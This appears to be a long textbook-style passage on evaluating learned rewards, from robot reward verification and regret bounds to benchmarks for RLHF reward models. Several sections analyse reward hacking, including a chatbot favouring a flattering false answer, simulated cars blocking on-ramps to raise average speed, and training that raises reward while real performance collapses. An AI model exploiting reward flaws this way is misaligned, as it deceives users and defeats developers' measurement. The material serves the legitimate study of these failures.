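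Human error also makes a strict test unreliable. If the person has an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly, they will get a perfect score on a ten-question test only about 60% of the time. A robot with the person's exact weights would fail the other 40% of the time. Before rejecting a robot, the assessor can repeat any question it got wrong.

### Accepting or rejecting an explanation

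Another option is to have the agent show which features contributed to its reward. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, use such explanations to find errors that the training data would not reveal. In their example, a car learns from drives in which dogs always cross the road with a person. Both the intended reward for stopping for people or dogs and a reward for stopping for people with dogs fit these drives. A car that learns to stop for people with dogs may not stop for a dog crossing alone.

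Their framework, REVEALE, works in a loop:

1. The agent uses ranked trajectories to estimate how probable each possible reward is, and adopts the most probable one.
2. A human tester picks a state from the training data. The agent reports its reward there and how much each feature influences it.
3. The tester accepts or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct influences or compares the explanation with one based on another plausible reward.
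4. The agent rules out all rewards that conflict with the feedback. The loop repeats until one reward passes every test.

Suppose the delivery robot explains that it loses 1 point for a near pass, and the person rejects this. The robot then proposes a loss of 3 points, and the person says this is closer to what they want. If "closer" refers to the ordinary distance between the numbers, the near-pass weight must be below -2. Every weight below -2 leads to route B, even though the person never named a number.

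Mahmud and colleagues compare three ways of calculating a feature's influence. The gradient is the change in reward for a small change in the feature. A saliency map uses the gradient's absolute value. LIME fits a linear formula to the rewards of similar states.

For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who supplies one correct gradient has specified the whole reward. A correct saliency map shows the size of each weight but not its sign, so with d features it leaves up to 2ᵈ possible rewards. For the delivery robot, the map would show 1, 1 and 10 whether the robot avoided people or sought them out.

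The researchers tested the framework in five simulated domains where the training data hid something important. For example, water in WaterWorld always appeared in the same places during training but not during testing, and LavaLand's training data contained no lava. The table shows the average reward in new test situations when the tester compared only explanations.

| Domain | Ranked trajectories only | With gradients | With saliency maps | With LIME | Best possible |
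|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | -6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | -4.19 | -2.01 | -15.6 | -2.01 | -2.00 |
| LavaLand | -7.72 | -2.50 | -5.50 | -2.50 | -2.50 |
| Route planning | -6.20 | -4.41 | -4.51 | -5.07 | -3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Gradients helped in every domain. Saliency maps made the car in DogWalk perform much worse than it did with no explanations, because they showed that dogs mattered but not whether meeting one was good or bad. More trajectories could not replace the explanations. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further trajectories revealed nothing about the new situations.

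Some danger remains that the averages don't show. With gradients or LIME, the DogWalk car still encountered risky states 11% of the time. Such encounters carried a large penalty, so this rate is hard to reconcile with an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In CoinRush, the worst run with gradients earned 17.7, well below the average of 29.11.

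The amount of feedback needed may also be a problem. In theory, seven comparisons between random explanations should remove about 99% of the possible linear rewards, but in the experiments accuracy peaked only after 64 comparisons for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks. The paper reports no study with human testers, who might find it hard to judge hundreds of lists of numbers.

Mahmud and colleagues argue that value alignment verification can detect a misaligned reward but not repair it, and that it cannot check behaviour in situations absent from training. The second criticism is fair for tests based on familiar trajectories, but less fair when the assessor can read the weights, which for a linear reward provide the same information as a gradient.

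### A bound on a loss that nobody can observe

A pass-or-fail test based on a few answers ignores how much the remaining uncertainty could matter. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate the loss an agent might cause under many rewards the person could have. The previous section averaged a distance over candidate rewards, whereas this method reports a high percentile of the regret:

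1. Use demonstrations to calculate how probable each possible reward is, assuming that the person usually, but not always, chooses good actions.
2. Draw a large sample of rewards according to these probabilities.
3. For each sampled reward, calculate the agent's regret.
4. Sort the regrets and report a high percentile, such as the 95th.

With few samples, the estimated percentile may be too low, so the method moves further up the sorted list:

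k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 - α)) - 1/2⌉

N is the number of samples, α is the percentile as a fraction, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 samples, the method reports the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th.

For the delivery robot, suppose the person's near-pass weight is equally likely to be any whole number from -1 to -5 and the assessor knows the other two weights. The person then demonstrates route B. Under the usual choice model, the probabilities become:

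| Possible near-pass weight | Probability | Regret if the robot takes A | Regret if the robot takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 6.5% | 0 | 1 |
| -2 | 21.3% | 2 | 0 |
| -3 | 24.0% | 5 | 0 |
| -4 | 24.1% | 8 | 0 |
| -5 | 24.1% | 11 | 0 |

For a robot that takes A, the 95th-percentile regret is 11, so an assessor with a tolerance of 2 would reject the robot. The hidden regret is 8, so this bound is correct but pessimistic. For a robot that takes B, the bound is 1, because the first row has a probability above 5%. If the person demonstrates B a second time, the first row's probability falls to 1.9% and the bound drops to 0.

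These numbers depend on the rewards the assessor considers possible. If the near-pass weight could be any whole number from -1 to -100, the bound for route A would be about 280. The demonstration rules out weights that are too mild, but not ones that are extremely harsh.

Brown and Niekum tested their method on 200 random grids of 81 squares, each with one of eight kinds of terrain. An older method by Syed and Schapire provides a stricter guarantee from the same demonstrations:

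| Demonstrations | 95th-percentile bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |
| 23,146 | Not tested | 0.94 |

The rewards in these grids were scaled so that no policy could lose more than 10, which makes the first three figures in the last column uninformative. The new bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. The 99th-percentile bound was at least as high in every case and was only slightly higher, at 1.14 after one demonstration and 0.15 after nine.

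A second experiment ranked three driving policies using one demonstration of safe driving. The demonstrator avoided collisions but changed lanes at random. The first policy drove safely and preferred the right lane, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked them correctly. A cruder bound, based on how often each feature occurred, put the safe policy last at 5.51. Its preference for the right lane made it look unlike the demonstration, and collisions were too rare to affect the comparison much.

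The main weakness is that the bounds depend on an assumption about how reliable the person is. When 20% of the demonstrated actions were random, the bounds remained accurate if the method assumed moderately reliable demonstrations. If it assumed nearly perfect demonstrations, it also learned from the mistakes and often reported a bound below the true loss. An assessor who is unsure how careful the person was should assume less reliability and accept a looser bound.

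The method also needed a lot of computation, because it had to find the best policy for every sampled reward. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoided this step during reward learning by using preferences between demonstrations. Checking a candidate reward against a preference requires only the returns of two existing trajectories. They also trained a neural network to extract features from images and varied only the weights of those features. A laptop could draw 100,000 possible rewards for an Atari game in five minutes. They used the resulting bounds to rank policies by risk and to detect policies that exploited flaws in the learned reward.

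### When the robot has seen enough

An assessor can also use a bound to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) has the robot request demonstrations where its loss might be large, and proposes a stopping rule based on performance. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) develops this rule into a general test of whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

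They first divide the regret by the regret of a policy that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V* - V) / (V* - V_random)

V*, V and V_random are the person's average returns from the best policy, the robot's policy and random actions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as random. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, so the person can set a tolerance as a percentage. If the delivery robot chose among its three routes at random, the person's average return would be -15.67. Route A therefore has a normalised regret of 8/5.67 = 1.41, which is worse than choosing at random.

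After each demonstration, the robot updates the probabilities and recalculates its best policy. It stops when the upper confidence limit on the 95th percentile of its normalised regret falls below the tolerance. Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. Under the first, the robot stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. Under the second, it stops when the policy correctly predicts a set of demonstrations it has not learned from.

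They tested the rules in a grid, a driving simulator, Lunar Lander and a task in which a robot must avoid lava. They scored each rule with F1, which is 1 when a rule makes no errors and falls with both premature stops and needless requests for demonstrations. In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the prediction rule. Stopping when the policy stayed unchanged sometimes took even fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same because it is right or because the latest demonstrations repeat what the robot already knows.

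The regret rule wrongly declared the robot ready less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In the grid and driving tasks, the robot needed about 13% fewer demonstrations when it could choose where the next one took place. Syed and Schapire's guarantee would require far more demonstrations, about 3.7 million for a tolerance of 0.1 and 146,166 even for a tolerance of 0.5.

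Eleven people also taught the robot, without knowing which rule was in use. They either received a reward function or designed their own, and afterwards rated how well the learned policy matched it. The tolerance for the regret rule was 0.3.

| | Regret rule | Unchanged policy | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
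| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not significant. It also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, probably because people chose informative examples. Even with explicit rewards, an average of 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal.

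If the person already has a robot that works safely, the assessor may only need to know whether a new one is better. For this case, Trinh and colleagues calculate a pessimistic bound on the improvement:

improvement = (V_new - V_old) / V_old

This formula works only when the old return is positive. If the old delivery robot takes C and the new one takes B, the person's return rises from -19 to -10, but the formula gives 9/(-19) = -0.47, which looks like a loss. Dividing by the absolute value of the old return gives the correct sign.

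The rules also assume that the robot and the person use the same features, so an assessor should check for missing features before relying on a low bound on the loss.

The bound should also cover the places where the robot will work. Suppose demonstrations on the original map have narrowed the near-pass weight to between -2 and -5. The regret of taking B is then 0 for every candidate. But on the new street, where the choice is between three minutes and one near pass, a robot that accepts the near pass could lose up to 2 points. The assessor can calculate this loss from the same candidates, and needs to ask the person for more demonstrations only if it is too large.

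## Measuring the reward models of language models

Chatbots are now the most common case of a hidden human reward. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers learn one from people's choices. Annotators read a prompt and two answers and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and a complete answer is a trajectory.

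Most of the earlier measures can't be applied to the reward models of language models. A reward model has millions or billions of parameters, none of which stands for honesty or tact, so an assessor can't compare its weights with a person's. The assessor also has no true reward from which to calculate a distance or a regret. Training usually relies on the choice model from earlier sections, known in this field as the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt would change none of its predictions. Rewards for answers to different prompts are therefore not comparable.

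### Accuracy and its ceiling

The standard measure is accuracy on held-out choices, meaning choices that the reward model did not learn from:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / (number of pairs)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. This measure is the prediction accuracy from earlier sections, and without ties it contains the same information as TAC. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the true reward. In practice, annotators' choices have to be used in place of the true reward, and annotators disagree.

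Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of pairs. If a share p of all annotators would choose the first answer in a pair, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². A reward model can do no better than side with the majority every time, which matches a random annotator with probability p or 1 - p, whichever is larger. The best possible accuracy then depends on where the disagreement lies:

| Pattern behind 75% agreement | Best possible accuracy | Majority preferences reversed by a model that scores 75% |
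|---|---|---|
| Every pair is equally hard, and 85% of annotators choose the same answer | 85% | About 15% |
| Half the pairs are obvious and half are coin flips | 75% | None |

Every other pattern gives a ceiling between these two. Accuracy can show that a reward model is poor, since a score of 60% means it misses preferences most annotators share. A score of 90% would suggest that test data had leaked into training or that the test was too small. But a score of 75% could belong to a flawless model or to one that reverses one in seven preferences. To tell these models apart, the assessor needs several annotators for each pair.

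Replacing the annotators with AI judges raises agreement without necessarily raising accuracy. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. But the models tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably relied on similar cues and made many of the same mistakes.

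### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the ceiling by using answers whose quality someone can check. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25%. This is harder than judging pairs, because a model that got each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on only 73% of prompts. The ties area has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

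The best reward model in the original paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench. Because the benchmark relies on checkable answers, it covers little of what people simply like or dislike.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores on RewardBench 2 and on two benchmarks based on human preferences. It turns every test into a choice between two answers, which raises the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in the original format and 90.1% in the two-answer format.

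| Model used as a judge | RewardBench 2, pairs | HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 93.1 | 79.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 92.6 | 76.0 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0 | 78.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 87.8 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

The small Qwen model scores only a few points below far more capable systems. On the two human-preference benchmarks, the scores may be close partly because disagreement among annotators limits how high any model can score.

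Newer benchmarks are narrower. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, and *PRMB* (2026) tests them on long counselling conversations. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examines whether reward models are calibrated, meaning that when a model implies a 70% probability that an answer is best, it is right 70% of the time. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate on RewardBench 2, but the rankings by calibration and by accuracy did not fully match.

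### Does a high score predict a better chatbot?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts a language model's performance depends on how developers use the reward. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models with N = 16 and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and average performance on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

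They also trained a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 across nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the language model's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Five from another family or trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |
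| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, improved the language model by only 0.4 points. Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark score and the language model's result, but the correlation is -0.72 without the three deliberately poor reward models. The benchmark can identify a very poor reward model, but choosing the top scorer among the decent ones would have been a mistake here. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, instead of using the high-scoring reward model directly.

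*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, scores on the first RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better chat performance, and that the reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

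Better benchmarks may close some of the gap, but the evidence is limited. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores correlate significantly better with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do. *PRMB* reports a rank correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results in counselling, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that it tested about nine reward models, so a few models changing rank could produce that difference. *PRMB* also scored the chosen answers by their similarity to a counsellor's answer, which is a questionable measure of good counselling.

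Some reward models write a short judgement before picking an answer. Lai and colleagues suggest checking the reasons in that judgement as well as the choice. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but it does so because the answer has bullet points. A language model trained on such judgements could learn to write bullet points without the sympathy.

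Two of these reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had nearly identical accuracy on all three benchmarks. When each trained the same language model, the rewards rose steadily in both cases, but with RRM-32B the language model's real performance collapsed. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues count only choices that are right for the right reasons:

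fidelity = accuracy × (1 - share of correct choices with the wrong reasons)

This gives 31% for RRM-32B and 44% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models they used for training, fidelity correlated with the language model's final performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations across the six remaining models in the published tables are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, so fidelity still looks better, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Gemini 3 Pro helped write the reference explanations and then graded every model against them, including itself, so its near-perfect marks for reasoning mean little.

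### Why accuracy does not limit the loss

A reward model's accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, but training changes which answers the language model writes. Suppose a chatbot gives a flattering, false answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts. This answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. All other answers have true rewards between 0.4 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them perfectly. About 0.02% of random pairs contain the flattering answer, so accuracy is 99.98%. But the policy that maximises the learned reward gives the flattering answer every time and loses 0.9 relative to the best answer, the largest loss possible.

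The same example shows why best-of-N is less affected by the reward model's errors. With 16 samples, the flattering answer appears among them about 0.16% of the time, so the reward model can rarely select it. With 10,000 samples, it appears 63% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that performance can fall in this way when N is too large, and its experiments with grade-school mathematics show the same decline.

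Huang and colleagues also prove that a small average error cannot guarantee a small regret, however cleverly the developer uses the reward model. They measure the error as the mean squared difference ε² between the learned and true rewards, averaged over answers from the original language model. The other quantity is coverage, C, which measures how rarely the original model writes the answers of some better policy:

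C = average of π*(y) / π(y), over answers y from the better policy

Here π*(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the better policy and the original model. If the better policy always gives one answer that the original model gives once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000. For any method of choosing answers, and any coverage level from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case in which

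regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 10,000 and an error of 0.0001, as in the flattery example, the regret can be at least 0.25. A cautious method that rejects rare answers with high rewards doesn't solve the problem. It will avoid the flattery but also miss a rare answer that really is excellent, and an assessor can't tell the two apart using the reward model alone. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better, but an assessor can't rule out a large loss just because the error on ordinary answers is low.

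### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this shift to define reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. It calls a learned or hand-written reward a proxy if the reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the language model before RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes rewards that had no positive correlation with the true reward to begin with, and it makes the base policy's true reward a natural threshold for failure.

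One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But when the researchers trained autonomous cars to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, and the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true return fell from about -2,300 to -57,400.

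Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain - √((1 - r²) × χ²))

Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For answers to a single prompt, it equals the new policy's coverage C minus 1. If r = 0.9 and a policy gains 1.5 on the proxy with χ² = 4, its true gain is at least 0.70. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2 but χ² to 25, the bound drops to -0.20, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

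In their RLHF experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The original language model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training on the proxy without a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced this to 9.16. With the usual penalty, based on KL divergence, the score was 16.81, and with a penalty based on χ² it was 16.94. These gains over the original model are small, and the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer with real users couldn't measure. They didn't train a policy directly on the large reward model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

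*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a tight KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy could then write a wildly overrated answer very rarely and behave normally otherwise. Its average proxy reward could be arbitrarily high, with almost no divergence from the original model and no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which appeared to have light tails. This may therefore not be a current problem, but they point out that future reward models could differ.

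### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by scoring answers too similarly for the language model to learn quickly. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread over the answers the language model is likely to write. Suppose a reward model ranks four likely answers perfectly but scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. Its accuracy is 100%, but the training gradient is almost zero. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power -1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of 10.

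To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. All six were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
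| Trained on other answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance, -0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers and -0.51 for accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the artificial sixth model, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Variance matters mainly early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could fall, because the language model began to exploit their errors.

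Variance depends on the answers a language model tends to write, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with public reward models, and it agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding about model families, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models for every language model. An assessor should sample answers from the language model in question, have people compare some of them, and report the reward model's accuracy and variance on that sample.

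### Which features the reward model pays for

Accuracy doesn't reveal what a reward model rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, recover something like the feature weights of earlier sections. They labelled the conversations in a public dataset of 160,800 human choices for 19 features, using GPT-4 Turbo. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the choices were meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and a positive tone, which a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted a linear formula to the rewards:

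r(t) = α + Σ β_k × t_k + remainder

Here t_k is 1 if text t has feature k and 0 if not, and α is a separate constant for each prompt, because rewards are not comparable across prompts. The coefficient β_k is the feature imprint, the number of points feature k adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

The researchers compared a small open reward model before and after training on this dataset. The imprint of harmlessness rose from -0.85 to 2.09, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Rewards after training ranged from about -8.5 to 6.2. Training therefore moved the reward towards the intended features, but the model still rewarded eloquence.

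An imprint is less reliable than a weight read from a linear reward. A label of 0 or 1 cannot distinguish a slightly harmful answer from an extremely harmful one, and a feature that nobody labelled can inflate the imprint of a related one. The imprints also describe only the reward model. To measure feature alignment, an assessor could fit the same features to the annotators' choices and compare the two lists, as we did with the weights of the robot and the person.

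Their second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of training pairs in which the reward model gives the rejected answer the higher reward. It equals 1 minus the model's accuracy on those pairs. Resistance fell from 43% before training to 26% after.

| Reward model's ranking, before and after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 48% | 86% |
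| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |

On the pairs that the reward model still ranked differently from the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo's choice usually matched the reward model's. Revel and colleagues conclude that unclear or noisy choices cause part of the resistance. This is plausible, since annotators who agreed 75% of the time would leave even a perfect reward model with a resistance of 15% to 25%. But both models could also be wrong about what people want in the same way. Fresh human judgements on the disputed pairs would help to settle this.

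The third measure, robustness, tests whether the ranking stays the same when the texts are mildly rewritten. The researchers had the texts rewritten, labelled the features again and checked which changes made the reward model contradict the human choice. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made these contradictions more likely. Because the assessor changes the text directly, this test can expose a cause that the regression only suggests. However, a rewrite may alter more than the tone.

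### Lessons from evaluation metrics

Researchers had met many of these problems before, in automatic metrics for translations and summaries. Like a reward model, such a metric gives a text a score that should match human judgement. Early metrics counted the words that a text shared with a reference. When researchers trained language models to maximise those counts, the models produced clumsy text full of words from the reference. Metrics that compared meanings reduced the problem, and researchers began to validate each new metric against human ratings before using it as a reward.

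Gehrmann argues that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics repeat each other's mistakes because researchers in each field rarely read the other's work. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10% of citations were from one field to the other. Both fields struggle with scores that reward superficial features, and both have built benchmarks for similar tasks without testing the other's tools. For example, the researchers behind one reward-model benchmark concluded that difficult translations required more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann tried a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022. It scored 86% on translations from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and was one point behind the best model on translations from English into German. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% against GPT-4o's 71% from German and 77% from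 Chinese. The metric was therefore a useful baseline but not a general replacement.

The two uses still need separate scores. Once developers train on a metric, a rising score may only mean that the language model has learned to exploit it. An assessor should therefore judge the finished chatbot by new human comparisons of its own answers, rather than by the reward model used to train it or a similar one that misses the same errors.

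## When people's answers misstate what they want

Fresh human judgements are the best check on a robot or a chatbot, but an assessor still has to interpret them. A person who picks one route over another may prefer it, but they may also have planned badly, judged the routes by a rule the assessor didn't expect, or missed something that happened on one of them. The assessor would infer a different hidden reward from the same choice under each of these explanations.

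### What unlimited data would reveal

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an assessor could learn about a person's reward by watching them act in every situation, as often as the assessor liked. If the person always acts optimally, the assessor learns which policies are best but usually not how the person ranks the rest. If the person makes mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer in the way the usual choice model predicts, the assessor can recover the whole ranking of policies. The only changes to the reward that the assessor cannot detect are then potential-based shaping and redistribution, which don't affect the ranking in the environment where the assessor watched.

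Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose a ramp makes the delivery robot spill its load 10% of the time. One reward gives -10 for a spill on the ramp and 0 otherwise, and another gives +80 for a spill and -10 otherwise. Both average -1 per crossing, so they lead to identical behaviour. If ice raises the chance of a spill to 50%, the averages become -5 and +35, and a robot with the second reward would seek out the ramp.

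Changing the discount factor can do similar damage. In the earlier two-state example, the robot earned 1 point for each step that ended at the door. Shaping with a potential of 4 at the door and a discount factor of 0.5 changes this to 3 points for arriving, -1 for staying and -4 for leaving. At that discount factor, the best policy is still to go to the door and stay there. But if the robot uses these rewards with a discount factor of 0.9, going to the door and staying earns 3 - 9 = -6, while waiting on the street earns 0.

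Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny change in the discount factor or in how moves work removes the guarantee. Two rewards that fit the same data can then be as far apart as their STARC distance allows. The proof for changed moves requires a reward that can vary freely with the outcome of each step. A reward with weights only for minutes, near passes and spills could not give +80 for a spill on the ramp, so a simple reward transfers better if it is realistic.

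Choices between trajectories have similar limits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that people who sometimes err can reveal more than people who never do. Under the choice model, the person in the running example picks A over C 73% of the time. The assessor can infer from this rate that the two differ by 1 point, whereas error-free answers would reveal only that the person prefers A. This works poorly for large differences because errors are rare. The person would pick A over B only about once in 3,000 questions. Real errors also may not follow the model.

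Gambles are a more practical way to learn the size of a preference. The assessor could offer route A for certain or a coin flip between B and C. The person's returns for A, B and C are -18, -10 and -19, so they should choose the coin flip, which averages -14.5. Someone with the same ranking but a return of -11 for A would choose A. A dislike of risk would distort the answers, though.

### Goals or mistakes

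These results assume that the assessor knows how a person's reward turns into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias. Behaviour reveals only what the two produce together. Someone who always takes route B could fit any row of this table:

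| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Dislikes delays, near passes and spills | Picks the best route |
| Likes delays, near passes and spills | Picks the worst route |
| Cares about nothing | Takes route B whatever the reward |
| Wants only to do what they already do | Takes the most rewarding action at each step |

Observing more behaviour cannot rule out any row of the table, because we can extend every row to match the person's behaviour in all situations. Asking the person questions doesn't help either, since their answers are also behaviour. If an agent has to act without further assumptions, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

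Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it must include a lot of detail about human biases. This second argument is weaker, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so a complicated explanation might still be the simplest one that produces it. Even without the second argument, though, simplicity gives little reason to reject the reversed reward.

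The usual reply is that a few modest assumptions rule out most of the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that people often agree about one another's goals, which means people must already share such assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) first assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption does not rule out the reversed reward, so the paper also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher knows the person's reward in some tasks.

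An assessor could ask the person to play a delivery game that rewards only speed. Because the reward is known, the person's mistakes in the game would help the assessor interpret their other demonstrations. In sport, the goal is often known already. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis server who wants to win the game. Knowing that goal makes it easier to infer what the server believes.

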